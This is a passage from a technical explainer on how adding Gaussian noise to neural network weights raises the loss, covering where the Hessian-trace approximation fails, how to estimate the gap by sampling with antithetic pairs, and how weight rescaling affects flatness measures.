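| x²/2 + x⁴ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |

The Hessian of x⁴ is zero at the minimum, so the formula gives zero at every σ, but the gap is 3σ⁴. The next term in the expansion accounts for the whole gap, because the fourth derivative is 24 and (σ⁴/8) × 24 = 3σ⁴.

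For |x|, adding further terms cannot help, because the slope jumps from −1 to 1 at the minimum and the Hessian does not exist there. The gap there is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, so it grows in proportion to σ instead of σ². At x = 0.001, just off the minimum, the second derivative exists but equals zero. The gap estimated from it is therefore zero, while the true gap at σ = 0.1 is about 0.079.

This case is relevant because many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, and each unit puts kinks in the loss. However, Ahn and colleagues use a definition of flatness that assumes the loss has four continuous derivatives near its minima. Averaging over many training examples spreads the kinks out and makes each one small, but a Hessian calculated at one point still misses the kinks that the noise will cross.

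For 1 − cos(10x), the formula overestimates the gap. The true gap is 1 − exp(−50σ²), which can never exceed 1 because the loss levels off and then falls again, but at σ = 1 the formula gives 50. The formula also overestimates the gap when a narrow well sits inside a broader valley. Suppose the well is shaped like an inverted bell curve, 0.01 deep and with a width (standard deviation) of 0.001. Its curvature is 10,000, so according to the formula it adds 0.5 to the gap at σ = 0.01. It actually adds only 0.009, because it cannot add more than its depth.

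For the loss x²/2 + x⁴, the formula underestimates the gap. It includes the quadratic part's contribution of 0.125 but ignores the quartic part's 0.1875. Unlike x⁴ alone, this loss has a positive Hessian at its minimum, so the error can't be detected from the Hessian there.

### Tests on real networks

Zhang, Li and Ju tested the formula on networks they had fine-tuned for new tasks. The rise in training loss, averaged over 100 noise draws, differed by less than 3% from (σ²/2) Tr H, calculated from the Hessian. They used different ranges of σ for different architectures because the typical size of the weights differed. In their related training experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01. These results support the formula for small noise in networks that already fit their data well.

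Springer and colleagues measured the loss further from the trained weights. In Appendix D of their paper, they drew one Gaussian noise vector ε, scaled to the initial size of each layer's weights, and compared the loss L(θ + λε) at many values of λ with the quadratic approximation from the Hessian. The two agreed close to λ = 0, but at larger λ the true loss was substantially higher, as in the x²/2 + x⁴ example. They found the same pattern along a direction given by fine-tuning.

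According to the appendix, the test used three "OLMo-30B" models, trained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens. The "30B" is almost certainly a misprint for 30 million parameters, because the paper's description of its setup lists only models with 15, 30 and 90 million. The result therefore comes from three very small language models and one noise direction, and does not show at what σ the formula fails for a large model.

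The gap between the actual loss and the quadratic approximation matters for explaining the main result of Springer and colleagues, that longer training makes a model more sensitive to noise. Earlier research found that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to rise during training, a pattern known as progressive sharpening. If the loss were quadratic, rising curvature at the trained weights could account for all the extra sensitivity. Because the loss rises faster than the quadratic approximation at larger noise scales, Springer and colleagues conclude that progressive sharpening is only part of the explanation.

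Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, found the opposite error in image classifiers. They trained several standard networks until the loss had almost stopped falling, then plotted the loss along the gradient. Around the minimum, it rose more slowly than a quadratic. Over a wider range, one network's loss had a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one, along both the gradient and a random direction.

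Training behavior gives some support for this picture. On a quadratic with curvature λ, gradient descent with step size η converges if λ is less than 2/η and diverges if λ is greater. Real networks often reach a largest eigenvalue of about 2/η and then keep improving without converging or diverging. Ma and colleagues explain this with a loss that becomes less curved away from the minimum, so that the weights oscillate around the minimum without escaping. Their explanation comes from simplified losses, and the gradient is not a typical noise direction, so their curves do not directly contradict those of Springer and colleagues. Together, the two papers show that the sign of the formula's error can't be assumed.

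The failure is most extreme when the loss counts wrong answers. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and scored them on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores barely changed up to a certain noise scale, then collapsed beyond it. For Qwen2.5-7B, a statistical test showed with 99% confidence that noise of scale 0.01 left the safety score unchanged in more than 90% of directions.

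Inside such a basin the measured curvature is zero, so the trace formula predicts a gap of zero at every σ, even where the noise destroys the model. Some of this flatness comes from the scoring, which changes only in jumps, as classification error does. When Chen and colleagues used measures based on the probabilities, the landscape was smooth. They argue that the basins are more than an effect of rounding, because the models often reworded their solutions under noise and still reached the right answer. Either way, the Hessian at the centre of a basin contains no information about where its edge is.

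### Curvature over a region

The gap at a finite σ does have an exact relation to curvature, but to curvature over a region instead of at a point. Suppose a model already has noise of variance v, and one adds a tiny amount of further noise of variance dv. The small-noise formula applies to this addition, so the averaged loss rises by dv/2 times the average trace at the noisy models. Adding up these steps from v = 0 to v = σ² gives

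G_σ(θ) = ½ ∫₀^{σ²} E[Tr H(θ + √v ε)] dv.

The gap is σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, averaged over noisy copies of the model at every variance up to σ². If the loss has kinks, the average must count their sudden changes in slope as curvature. For the loss x²/2 + x⁴ at σ = 0.5, the curvature is 1 at the minimum but 2.5 on average. Using the average gives the correct gap of 0.3125, whereas using the curvature at the minimum gives 0.125.

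In a model with many parameters, noise of variance v puts nearly all the copies at a distance of about √(vd) from θ. The average therefore covers distances up to σ√d, with half its weight on distances greater than 71% of that maximum. The Hessian at θ describes the loss only very close to θ. It can be large because θ sits in a well too narrow to contain most of the noisy copies, or small because θ sits on the flat floor of a basin with steep walls. In both cases, the gap reflects the loss farther out.

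Plotting the gap divided by σ²/2 against σ is a simple way to check whether the loss is quadratic over the range of the noise. If it is, the plot is level and its height is the trace of the Hessian. A rising curve means the loss grows faster than a quadratic, as for x²/2 + x⁴, and a falling curve means it grows more slowly, as for 1 − cos(10x). For |x|, the curve rises without limit as σ approaches zero, which shows that the Hessian doesn't exist at x = 0.

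Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested whether the extra information is useful. They divided the gap by σ² and called the result the "finite-scale Hessian trace", although they proved that it approaches half the trace as σ goes to zero. The noise they used was large. It was proportional to each weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size in their main experiments.

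Cheng and colleagues tested pairs of trained models in which one model had both lower sharpness and smaller weights overall. They predicted that this model would have the smaller generalization gap and counted how often it did not. For an 18-layer image classifier without batch normalization (a common method of rescaling a network's internal signals), the prediction failed in 49.5% of pairs when they measured sharpness by the ordinary trace, about what chance would give. With the finite-scale version, it failed in 3.4%. For the same classifier with batch normalization, the two measures performed almost equally, with failure rates of 3.5% for the ordinary trace and 3.0% for the finite-scale version. For a wide network without batch normalization, the finite-scale version reduced the failure rate only from 51% to 40%. Curvature away from the trained weights can therefore carry information that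 the Hessian at those weights lacks, but how much depends on the network.

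## Estimating the gap by sampling

The gap is an average over infinitely many noisy models, so nobody can compute it exactly for a real network. Researchers instead estimate it by averaging the rise in loss over a limited number of noise draws. This estimate is right on average, but with few draws it can be far off, especially if the loss has a nonzero slope at the trained weights.

### The procedure

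1. Fix the evaluation data, and switch off anything random inside the model, such as dropout (a training method that disables units at random).
2. Compute L(θ) on those data and save a copy of the weights.
3. Draw a fresh ε from N(0, I) and set the weights to θ + σε.
4. Compute the loss on the same data and record the rise, D = L(θ + σε) − L(θ).
5. Restore the weights from the saved copy.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are K rises.
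7. Report the mean of the K rises and its standard error, s/√K, where s is their standard deviation.

This takes K + 1 evaluations of the loss and no gradients. Restoring the weights from a copy is safer than subtracting the noise, because the small rounding errors from each addition and subtraction build up over many draws.

The estimate is unbiased because each D has expected value E[L(θ + σε)] − L(θ), which is the definition of the gap, and averaging K of them doesn't change the expected value. This holds for any K and any σ, and it doesn't rely on the Taylor approximation. Quantities calculated from the estimate can still be biased. For example, if the true gap is 1 and the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5, the exponential of the estimate is on average 13% higher than e¹, because the exponential magnifies upward errors more than downward ones.

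### How much one draw varies

For small noise, the rise in a single draw is approximately

D ≈ σ g·ε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε,

as in the derivation of the trace formula. The linear term adds nothing to the average, but it does add variance. Since g·ε is a sum of independent entries multiplied by the slopes, its variance is the sum of the squared slopes, ‖g‖².

For the quadratic term, it helps to measure the noise along the Hessian's own perpendicular directions. Its components there, z₁ to z_d, are again independent standard Gaussians, so εᵀHε is the sum of λᵢzᵢ² over the eigenvalues λᵢ. Each zᵢ² has variance 2, so the sum has variance 2‖H‖_F², where ‖H‖_F² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The linear and quadratic terms are uncorrelated, because their product contains an odd number of noise entries and averages to zero. The variance of one draw is therefore

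Var(D) ≈ σ²‖g‖² + (σ⁴/2)‖H‖_F².

The earlier model with 10,010 parameters, which has ten eigenvalues of 100 and 10,000 of 0.1, has a gap of 0.1 at σ = 0.01. Its squared eigenvalues sum to 100,100, almost all of it from the ten steep directions. At the minimum, where the gradient is zero, one draw has a variance of 0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.022, or 22% of the gap. Averaging K draws divides the standard deviation by √K, so a standard error of 5% of the gap takes about 20 draws.

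At a minimum of the loss, the relative error of one draw is √2·‖H‖_F / Tr H. The noise scale cancels, and the number of parameters matters only through the eigenvalues, so a large model is not necessarily harder to measure than a small one. The number of draws needed depends on how evenly the curvature is spread over directions. If all 10,010 eigenvalues were equal, one draw would have an error of 1.4%. If a single eigenvalue made up the whole trace, the error would be 141%, and reaching 5% would take 800 draws. For 10,000 eigenvalues that follow the power law 1/i^p, reaching 5% takes 1 draw for p = 0.5, 14 for p = 1 and 320 for p = 2.

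When positive and negative curvatures nearly cancel, the gap is close to zero and the relative error becomes meaningless. At the saddle x² − y², the gap is zero, so the relative error is undefined. It is therefore better to report the standard error in units of loss than as a percentage of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues averaged 100 draws and found that the gap matched the trace formula to within 3%. For the 10,010-parameter model, 100 draws would give a standard error of 2.2%. If the curvature of their networks was spread about as evenly as in that model, 100 draws could not be expected to show a closer match.

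Now suppose the 10,010-parameter model is not at a minimum and its gradient has length 10. The gap is still 0.1, but the linear term adds 0.01² × 10² = 0.01 to the variance of each draw, twenty times as much as the quadratic term. The standard deviation of one draw is now larger than the gap, and reducing the error to 5% takes about 420 draws.

Trained models often have a nonzero gradient on the data used to measure the gap, for example because training stopped early or the data is held out. For the fitted line, the gradient is zero on the training data but (0, 2) on the two held-out points. The gap at σ = 0.1 happens to be 0.06 on both datasets, but the standard deviation of one draw is 0.08 on the training data and 0.22 on the held-out points.

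### Antithetic pairs

An antithetic pair uses each noise vector twice, once with each sign, and averages the two rises:

½[L(θ + σε) + L(θ − σε)] − L(θ).

The linear term is σg·ε in one evaluation and −σg·ε in the other, so it cancels exactly in every pair. The cubic term and all other odd-order terms cancel in the same way. The quadratic term is the same for both signs, so it remains. Since −ε is as likely as ε, the average over pairs is still the gap.

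For the model with a gradient of length 10, pairs reduce the variance to what it was at the minimum, so 20 pairs reach an error of 5%, using 40 evaluations instead of 420. At the minimum, there is no linear term to cancel, so the second evaluation in each pair adds no information. The 20 pairs then use twice as many evaluations as the 20 plain draws that would have been enough.

The table shows how many evaluations this model needs for a 5% error, assuming its loss is exactly quadratic and not counting the single evaluation of L(θ).

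| σ | Length of gradient | Gap | Evaluations, plain draws | Evaluations, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.001 | about 40,000 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 420 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 24 | 40 |

Pairs help most when the noise is small, because the linear term shrinks in proportion to σ while the gap shrinks in proportion to σ². For the same number of evaluations, they estimate the gap more precisely than plain draws if the linear term has more variance than the quadratic term, that is, when ‖g‖ > σ‖H‖_F/√2. For this model at σ = 0.01, this requires a gradient norm above 2.2.

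Checking this does not require the gradient or the Hessian. Half the difference between the two losses in a pair, ½[L(θ + σε) − L(θ − σε)], contains only the odd terms. If these half-differences vary more from pair to pair than the pair averages do, pairing gives a more precise estimate than independent draws for the same number of loss evaluations. A trial run of about ten pairs should usually be enough to choose the method for the remaining samples.

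### Pairs in training

Zhang and colleagues use the same cancellation in noise stability optimization, their method for training networks towards flat regions. Each step draws a noise vector ε, computes the gradients at θ + σε and θ − σε, and updates the weights using the average of the two gradients. The method can also average several pairs per step.

The reason for using pairs is slightly different here, because training needs the gradient of the averaged loss. The gradient at a noisy copy of the weights is

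g + σHε + (σ²/2)∇(εᵀHε) + …

On average, the third term pushes the weights towards a lower trace. The second term averages to zero, but it is usually much larger in any single draw, and it does not vanish at a minimum. In the 10,010-parameter model at σ = 0.01, it is a random vector with a typical length of about 3 even where the true gradient is zero. Pairs cancel this term, so they are useful for training even at a minimum, where they do not help measure the gap.

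The experiments support this. When Zhang and colleagues trained with one noisy gradient per step on three image datasets, test accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training. They also compared pairs against two independent draws per step, which take the same amount of computation. Pairs gave 3.6% higher test accuracy on average, and the trace of the Hessian at the end of training was 10.6% smaller than with unpaired noise. Using two pairs per step instead of one improved accuracy by a further 1.2%.

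For a 34-layer image classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they report a trace of 4,128 after ordinary training and 1,728 after training with pairs. By the trace formula, these correspond to gaps of about 0.21 and 0.09 at σ = 0.01. Across six datasets, the final trace was on average 15.8% lower than that of the best rival method on each dataset. A step with one pair requires two gradients, so training takes twice the usual computation.

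Ahn and colleagues instead use an algorithm that computes one extra gradient per step, at a randomly displaced copy of the weights, and removes the part of it that lies along the ordinary gradient. What remains is still mostly noise in any one step, so the algorithm takes small steps to average the noise out over many of them. They prove that it reaches an approximately flat minimum, but the guaranteed number of steps grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the error tolerance.

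### Data and comparisons between models

Both losses in a rise, L(θ) and L(θ + σε), must be computed on the same examples. Suppose the loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 2, and each loss is averaged over 1,000 examples. Each average then has a standard error of about 0.06. If the two averages came from different samples, their difference would have a standard error of about 0.09, almost as large as a gap of 0.1. On the same sample, only the variation in the rise matters. If the rise varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.01.

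That remaining error doesn't shrink with more noise draws. In this example, 20 draws might reduce the error from the noise to 0.005, and 200 draws to 0.0016, but the error from having only 1,000 examples would stay at about 0.01. The standard error in step 7 leaves it out because the calculation assumes a fixed dataset. That is enough for a claim about the gap on that dataset, but a claim about new data from the same source also requires an estimate of how much the average rise varies between examples. For text, it is safer to count documents as the examples than tokens, because the tokens in a document are related and a model tends to do well or badly on them together.

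Models of the same shape can also share their noise draws. Suppose one model has the Hessian H from the running example and another has 1.1H, so their gaps are 0.10 and 0.11. Measuring the difference of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.0025 would take about 180 independent draws for each model. If both models get the same noise, their rises in loss vary together, and a single draw is enough.

Real models are rarely so alike. Sharing draws should help most with checkpoints from one training run, or with a model before and after fine-tuning, because their steep directions probably overlap. Two networks trained from different random starts have their internal units in unrelated orders, so the same entry of ε disturbs weights with different roles. Sharing draws then helps little, although it does no harm at a minimum of the loss.

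If a network uses batch normalization, the experimenter must decide how to handle its stored averages before starting the measurement. During training, the network computes the mean and variance of its signals from the current batch of examples. After training, it uses stored averages of these values instead. Noise in the weights changes the signals, so the stored averages no longer match them. For example, if a unit has 1,000 inputs of typical size 1, noise with σ = 0.01 adds about 0.1 to the variance of its signal. If the variance was 1, it rises by about 10%, and this effect can build up from layer to layer.

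Keeping the stored averages measures the damage to the model as it is, which is what matters for faulty hardware. Recomputing them for every noisy copy corrects some of the damage and usually gives a smaller gap. Either choice is defensible, but L(θ) and the noisy losses must use the same one. In step 5, restoring the weights alone does not restore the model if the software updates the stored averages during evaluation.

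### Noise that is too large or too small

At large σ, a few draws can dominate the average. If 99 draws in 100 raise the loss by 0.05 and the other one raises it by 10, the true gap is about 0.15. A sample of 20 draws has an 82% chance of missing the bad case, in which case the estimated gap is 0.05 with a standard error of zero. The standard error is therefore least reliable when the tail is heaviest. Plotting all the individual rises and checking whether the mean jumps when the number of draws doubles gives some protection. The median is more stable, but it does not estimate the gap. Discarding draws in which the loss overflowed is worse, because it removes the most damaged models.

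Averaging perplexity makes the problem worse. If the cross-entropy rises by λx²/2 at distance x along some direction, noise in that direction multiplies the average perplexity by 1/√(1 − λσ²). With λ = 100, this factor is 1.005 at σ = 0.01, 2.3 at σ = 0.09, and infinite for σ ≥ 0.1. A real network's cross-entropy does not rise quadratically forever, so its average perplexity is finite, but that average can still depend almost entirely on draws too rare to appear in the sample. Averaging the cross-entropy before exponentiating avoids this.

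At small σ, rounding can bias the estimated gap in either direction. Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.05, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00024 apart, so a weight changes only if the noise exceeds half that distance. With σ = 0.00002, practically no weight of that size changes, and the model looks flat. With σ = 0.00005, about 1.5% of such weights change, and the noise that reaches the model has about a third of the intended variance. With σ = 0.0001, the variance is about 32% too high, because the weights that do change must move a full step.

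Holding the noisy weights in 32-bit precision fixes this. If that takes too much memory, one can at least measure the size of the change after rounding and report that instead of the intended σ. The loss should also be kept in 32-bit precision, because bfloat16 values near 2.5 are about 0.016 apart and a gap of 0.005 could vanish when the program stores the result.

These limits are a practical reason to sweep over several noise scales. Another reason is that two models can change order as σ grows. A sensible range starts where the rise in loss is just larger than its standard error and ends where the model is close to useless. Doubling σ each time covers a wide range with few scales. Eight scales with 20 pairs each take 321 evaluations, including the one for L(θ).

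Reusing the same noise vectors at every scale is a good idea. For a quadratic loss at its minimum, a set of vectors that makes the gap 10% too high at one σ makes it 10% too high at all of them. The curve of the gap divided by σ²/2 then stays level, as it should, and only its height is wrong. With fresh noise at each scale, the curve would vary by several per cent, which someone could mistake for a departure from the quadratic. The drawback of reusing the vectors is that the errors along the curve are no longer independent, so agreement among eight points does not confirm that the height is right.

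### How many draws researchers use

Three draws can be enough for a study that compares many models. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared language models trained with AdamW to ones trained with Muon. These are two optimizers, or rules for turning gradients into weight changes. The models had 30 million to 600 million parameters. For each model and noise level, they measured the rise in loss on about 4.19 million held-out tokens and averaged it over three draws. They scaled the noise for each weight matrix to a fraction δ of the matrix's length, with δ ranging from 0.002 to 0.56. For a matrix with weights of typical size 0.05, δ = 0.02 corresponds to σ = 0.001.

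Three draws give an imprecise estimate of the gap for any single model. If one draw had a relative standard deviation of 22%, as in the 10,010-parameter example, the mean of three would have a standard error of 13%. The spread is also hard to estimate from three values, so a 95% confidence interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors on either side, compared with 2.1 for 20 draws. The interval is therefore about ±56% of the gap with three draws and ±10% with 20.

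Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the main result, because models trained with Muon had the larger rise in loss in all 36 combinations of model size and training budget, at every δ from 0.005 to 0.2. Some details are less certain. In one case, the order of the two models by loss after noise switches back at the largest training budget, but by a margin of 0.003, which could easily be chance.

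Li and colleagues also omit noise levels below about δ = 0.02 from their figures, because the rise in loss there was no larger than the variation between random seeds. Antithetic pairs might have made the rise measurable in some of that range, if the linear term caused most of the variation.

They used more draws in a toy model, where each draw took less compute. The model was a single matrix that stores associations between pairs of vectors. They tested the same 16 noise directions for both optimizers and recorded the noise level at which the matrix lost half of its stored associations, instead of the average damage at a fixed noise level. A few disastrous draws affect such a threshold less than they affect a mean.

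### Hutchinson's trace estimator

Hutchinson's estimator, a common way to estimate the trace of the Hessian, also uses random vectors. It draws a vector z whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes zᵀHz. The average of this number is the trace, by the same argument that gives the trace formula for the gap. To get Hz without building the Hessian, the method takes the dot product of the gradient with z and differentiates the result. A final dot product with z gives zᵀHz.

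An antithetic pair approximates the same calculation, because its average rise in loss divided by σ²/2 approaches εᵀHε as σ goes to zero. With Gaussian vectors, both methods therefore have the same sampling error for small noise, and both need about 20 random vectors to estimate the trace of H for the 10,010-parameter model to within 5%.

Drawing each entry of z as +1 or −1 with equal probability can make Hutchinson's estimator more precise. The squares zᵢ² are then always 1, so the diagonal of the Hessian contributes no error. For the fitted line, with a trace of 12, every draw gives either 18 or 6, a standard deviation of 6, compared with 15.6 for Gaussian draws. But using ±1 noise to measure the gap itself would change the quantity being measured. At the minimum of x⁴, for example, the gap is 3σ⁴ with Gaussian noise and σ⁴ with ±1 noise.

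Adding noise takes less compute per draw than Hutchinson's method. As a rule of thumb, a gradient takes about as much compute as three evaluations of the loss, and a Hessian-vector product takes about as much as two gradients. One Hutchinson draw therefore takes about as much compute as six evaluations, or three antithetic pairs. It also needs much more memory, because differentiation requires the intermediate results of the whole network. Some of the fast routines in language-model software don't support second derivatives.

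The choice between sampling the gap and estimating the trace depends more on which quantity one needs than on compute. More draws make Hutchinson's estimate of the trace at the trained weights more precise, but even the exact trace can predict the gap poorly, because the gap depends on curvature over a whole region. Hutchinson's estimator is better for measuring the trace itself, because doing so with noise requires a tiny σ and the subtraction of two nearly equal losses. For the 10,010-parameter model at σ = 0.00001, the gap is 0.0000001, which is less than half the spacing between adjacent 32-bit numbers near 2.5.

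In TuneAhead, their program for predicting how well fine-tuning will turn out, Luo and colleagues use Gaussian noise instead of estimating the Hessian trace. At the end of the program's trial run, they apply the plain procedure, without pairs, to K independent noise vectors with a fixed σ. They say that Hessian-trace estimators are "unstable and prohibitively expensive for large language models". Their noise measure takes 0.8 to 1.4 minutes on a dataset of 2,500 to 5,000 examples.

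"Prohibitively" is probably too strong in general, since *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* computed products with the Hessian of a 120-billion-parameter model. It is more reasonable for a program meant to decide in a few minutes whether a training run is worth starting. The complaint about instability also applies partly to their own method. At small σ, a Gaussian draw of zᵀHz has the same relative error as an antithetic pair, and unpaired draws add error from the slope. After only 100 steps of fine-tuning, the model is unlikely to be at a minimum of the loss on its new data, so pairs could help considerably here.

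## Rescaled weights and the choice of noise

Two models can give identical outputs for every input and still have very different gaps, no matter how many noise draws are used to estimate them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) bases an objection to most measures of flatness on this fact. The usual reply is to scale the noise to the weights, but which of two models counts as flatter can depend on which of several scaling methods is used.

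### The objection

The argument has three premises.

1. Rescaling can leave a network's outputs unchanged. Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number α multiplies its output by α too. If someone multiplies all the weights leading into a layer of such units by α and divides all the weights leading out of it by α, the two changes cancel.
2. The same rescaling changes how flat the loss is around the model.
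3. Performance on new data depends only on the outputs, so the rescaled model performs exactly as well as the original.

So for every model that does well on new data, there are equally good models that are arbitrarily sharp. Flatness alone therefore cannot explain why the first model does well.

The second premise takes some calculation. Let Tr H₁ and Tr H₂ be the parts of the trace that come from the first and second layers. After the rescaling, the trace is

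Tr H₁/α² + α² Tr H₂.

With α = 0.1, the first layer's part is 100 times larger than before. For the gap there is an exact version, which holds at every σ:

L(αθ₁ + σε₁, θ₂/α + σε₂) = L(θ₁ + (σ/α)ε₁, θ₂ + σαε₂).

Rescaling the weights under fixed noise thus has the same effect as leaving the weights alone and rescaling the noise the opposite way.

Other measures have the same problem. For worst-case sharpness, Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its weight vector is only as long as the largest permitted perturbation. One permitted perturbation then sets the whole layer to zero, so the network gives the same output for every input. In deeper networks, they shrink every layer except the smallest and enlarge that one to compensate. This can raise the curvature in many directions, so ignoring a few steep ones doesn't solve the problem.

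They also consider the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays nearly constant, which is how they interpret Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition. That volume is infinite at every minimum, because the region extends infinitely far along the rescaled copies of the model. The boxes that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber actually used are a better measure, because rescaling only multiplies a box's volume by α to the power n₁ − n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If the layers are equally large, the volume stays the same.

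### A network with two weights

The earlier network that multiplies two weights and should output 1 is the smallest example. With half the squared error as its loss,

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²,

the gap at any minimum is half the earlier value:

G = ½[σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴].

At σ = 0.1, the gap is about 0.010 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1), although both networks output exactly 1 without noise. Most of the gap at (10, 0.1) comes from noise in the second weight. This noise has a standard deviation equal to the weight, and the first weight multiplies it by 10.

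With noise proportional to each weight, the noisy output is w₁(1 + σε₁) × w₂(1 + σε₂). Since w₁w₂ = 1, the individual weights drop out, and the gap is

½(2σ² + σ⁴) = 0.01005

at both points, as at every other minimum.

### How much of the problem training removes

Dinh and colleagues show that badly scaled models exist, but not whether training produces them. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) studies chains of single weights, like the one above but of any length. The flattest minima are the balanced ones, in which all the weights have the same magnitude. Gradient descent that starts near a sharp minimum moves along the valley of minima until it reaches one flat enough to settle in.

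"Flat enough" depends on the step size η. At a minimum of the two-weight loss, the largest eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂², and gradient descent can converge only where this is below 2/η. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, which rules out (10, 0.1), where the eigenvalue is 100.01, but allows (4, 0.25), where it is 16.06. The gap at (4, 0.25) is 0.080, eight times the gap at (1, 1). Training therefore removes the extreme cases but can leave differences large enough to decide a comparison between models.

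Rescaling also matters for methods that train on the averaged loss. In the two-weight network, minimising L_σ along the valley moves the weights towards (1, 1) without changing the output. Such balancing could in principle explain some of the fall in the trace that Zhang and colleagues report, although it could not by itself have improved their test accuracy.

Dinh and colleagues' second argument is that curvature depends on the choice of parameters. The loss (x − 1)² has a curvature of 2, but writing x as 10u and treating u as the parameter raises it to 200. A more realistic case is weight normalization, which stores a weight vector as a scale s times v/‖v‖. The length of v has no effect on the outputs, so multiplying v by 10 reduces the effect of the same noise on v to about a tenth. The same applies to weights followed by batch normalization. In the two-weight network, rescaling can raise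 the gap without limit but can't lower it below its value at (1, 1). With normalization, rescaling can also make a model look as flat as one likes.

Their conclusion is milder than the paper's title suggests. They accept that the minima found by standard training tend to be flatter when they generalise well, and ask anyone who defines flatness to specify the parametrization their definition applies to.

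### Noise scaled to the weights

Most people respond by making the noise relative to the size of the weights. They divide the weights into groups and give each weight noise with a standard deviation of σ times the root-mean-square weight of its group. A group can be a single weight, a filter (the weights leading into one unit) or a whole layer. All three choices give the noise the same expected squared length, σ²‖θ‖², but distribute it differently across the weights.

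If the noise on each weight is proportional to the weight's size, rescaling layers or units without changing the network's function leaves the average loss the same, because multiplying a weight by a constant multiplies its noise by the same constant. But small weights then get hardly any noise. If someone has set 90% of a network's weights to zero to save memory, those weights get none. That is appropriate if they will stay at zero, but fine-tuning may change them, and the measure then misses any curvature in those directions. The result also depends on how the software stores a parameter. A multiplier stored as 1 gets noise of σ, but the same multiplier stored as an offset of 0 from 1 gets none.

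Noise per filter follows the scaling that Li, Xu and colleagues introduced for plots of the loss. Rescaling whole layers doesn't change its effect, but rescaling a single unit can change it a lot. Suppose an output unit adds up two hidden units, each with an output of 1 and a weight of 1. Multiplying the first hidden unit's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the sum unchanged. The output unit's filter is now (0.1, 1), so the standard deviation of the noise in each weight falls from σ to 0.71σ, but one of those weights now multiplies an input of 10. The variance of the noise in the sum therefore rises from 2σ² to 51σ².

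Noise set per layer has this weakness too, but it changes weights that are zero and needs only one number per layer.

### Noise tied to initialization or to the trained matrix

Noise that depends on the trained weights can favour a model simply because its weights are smaller. Springer and colleagues avoid this by basing the noise scale on the initialization. Their noise has covariance γ²Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the initialization distribution and γ sets the size of the noise. If a layer's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, then γ = 0.1 gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 in that layer at every checkpoint.

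This accounts for layers that start at different scales and treats every checkpoint alike, but it doesn't correct for rescaling after training. If the small network's two weights had the same initial distribution, its gap would still depend on whether they ended at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1).

In their comparison of AdamW and Muon, Li, Gai and colleagues instead set the noise in each layer to a fraction of the trained matrix's length. Absolute and relative noise can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose the typical weight is 0.05 in model A and 0.10 in model B, and noise of 0.001 produces a gap of 0.02 in A and 0.01 in B. Noise at 2% of the typical weight is still 0.001 in A but 0.002 in B. If the loss is roughly quadratic, B's gap quadruples to 0.04, making B more fragile than A.

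Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use "isotropic Gaussian noise" as a stand-in for later changes to a language model whose direction is unknown in advance, such as edits to a single fact, and measure the loss on pretraining data. The term "isotropic" describes the shape of the noise but not its size, which could be one σ for the whole model or a fraction of each trained matrix's size. This choice matters when comparing models from different optimizers, as Watts and colleagues do, because those models may have weights of different sizes.

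Sometimes both scales lead to the same conclusion. In the linear network that Springer and colleagues analyse, two weights of √s each learn a single feature of strength s. With loss (w₁w₂ − s)², equal noise gives a gap of about 2σ²s, and noise proportional to the weights gives about 2σ²s². As s goes from 1 to 3, the gap grows threefold with equal noise and ninefold with proportional noise. In this simple network, at least, the finding that learning stronger features raises sensitivity holds on either scale.

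### Relative flatness and minimum sharpness

Two other remedies change how one summarises the Hessian. Petzka and colleagues pick one layer, with a weight matrix w whose rows w_s each lead into one unit, and define its relative flatness as

κ = the sum of (w_s · w_t) Tr H_st over all pairs of rows s and t,

where H_st holds the second derivatives that involve one weight from row s and one from row t. Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper loss. In the two-weight network, κ is w₁²w₂² for either layer, which is 1 at every minimum.

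Multiplying the layer's weights w by I + σA, where I is the identity matrix and A has independent standard Gaussian entries, adds noise σwA to them. The covariance formula ½ Tr(HΣ) then gives a gap of about σ²κ/2, so one could estimate the relative flatness κ by sampling, without computing second derivatives. Petzka and colleagues prove a similar relation using random orthogonal matrices in place of A.

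Rescaling whole layers leaves κ unchanged, and so does rescaling most single units. The exceptions are the units that feed the chosen layer. For these, one can first divide each unit's output by its standard deviation over the dataset. (The theorem uses the variance, but the scale cancels only with the standard deviation.) The main drawback is that κ describes a single layer. A network could be robust in that layer and fragile in all the others, and someone has to decide which layer to measure.

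Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, cover all the layers. They consider every layer-wise rescaling that preserves the outputs and take the smallest trace among them. For D layers without additive bias terms, this minimum has a closed form:

D × (Tr H₁ × Tr H₂ × … × Tr H_D)^(1/D).

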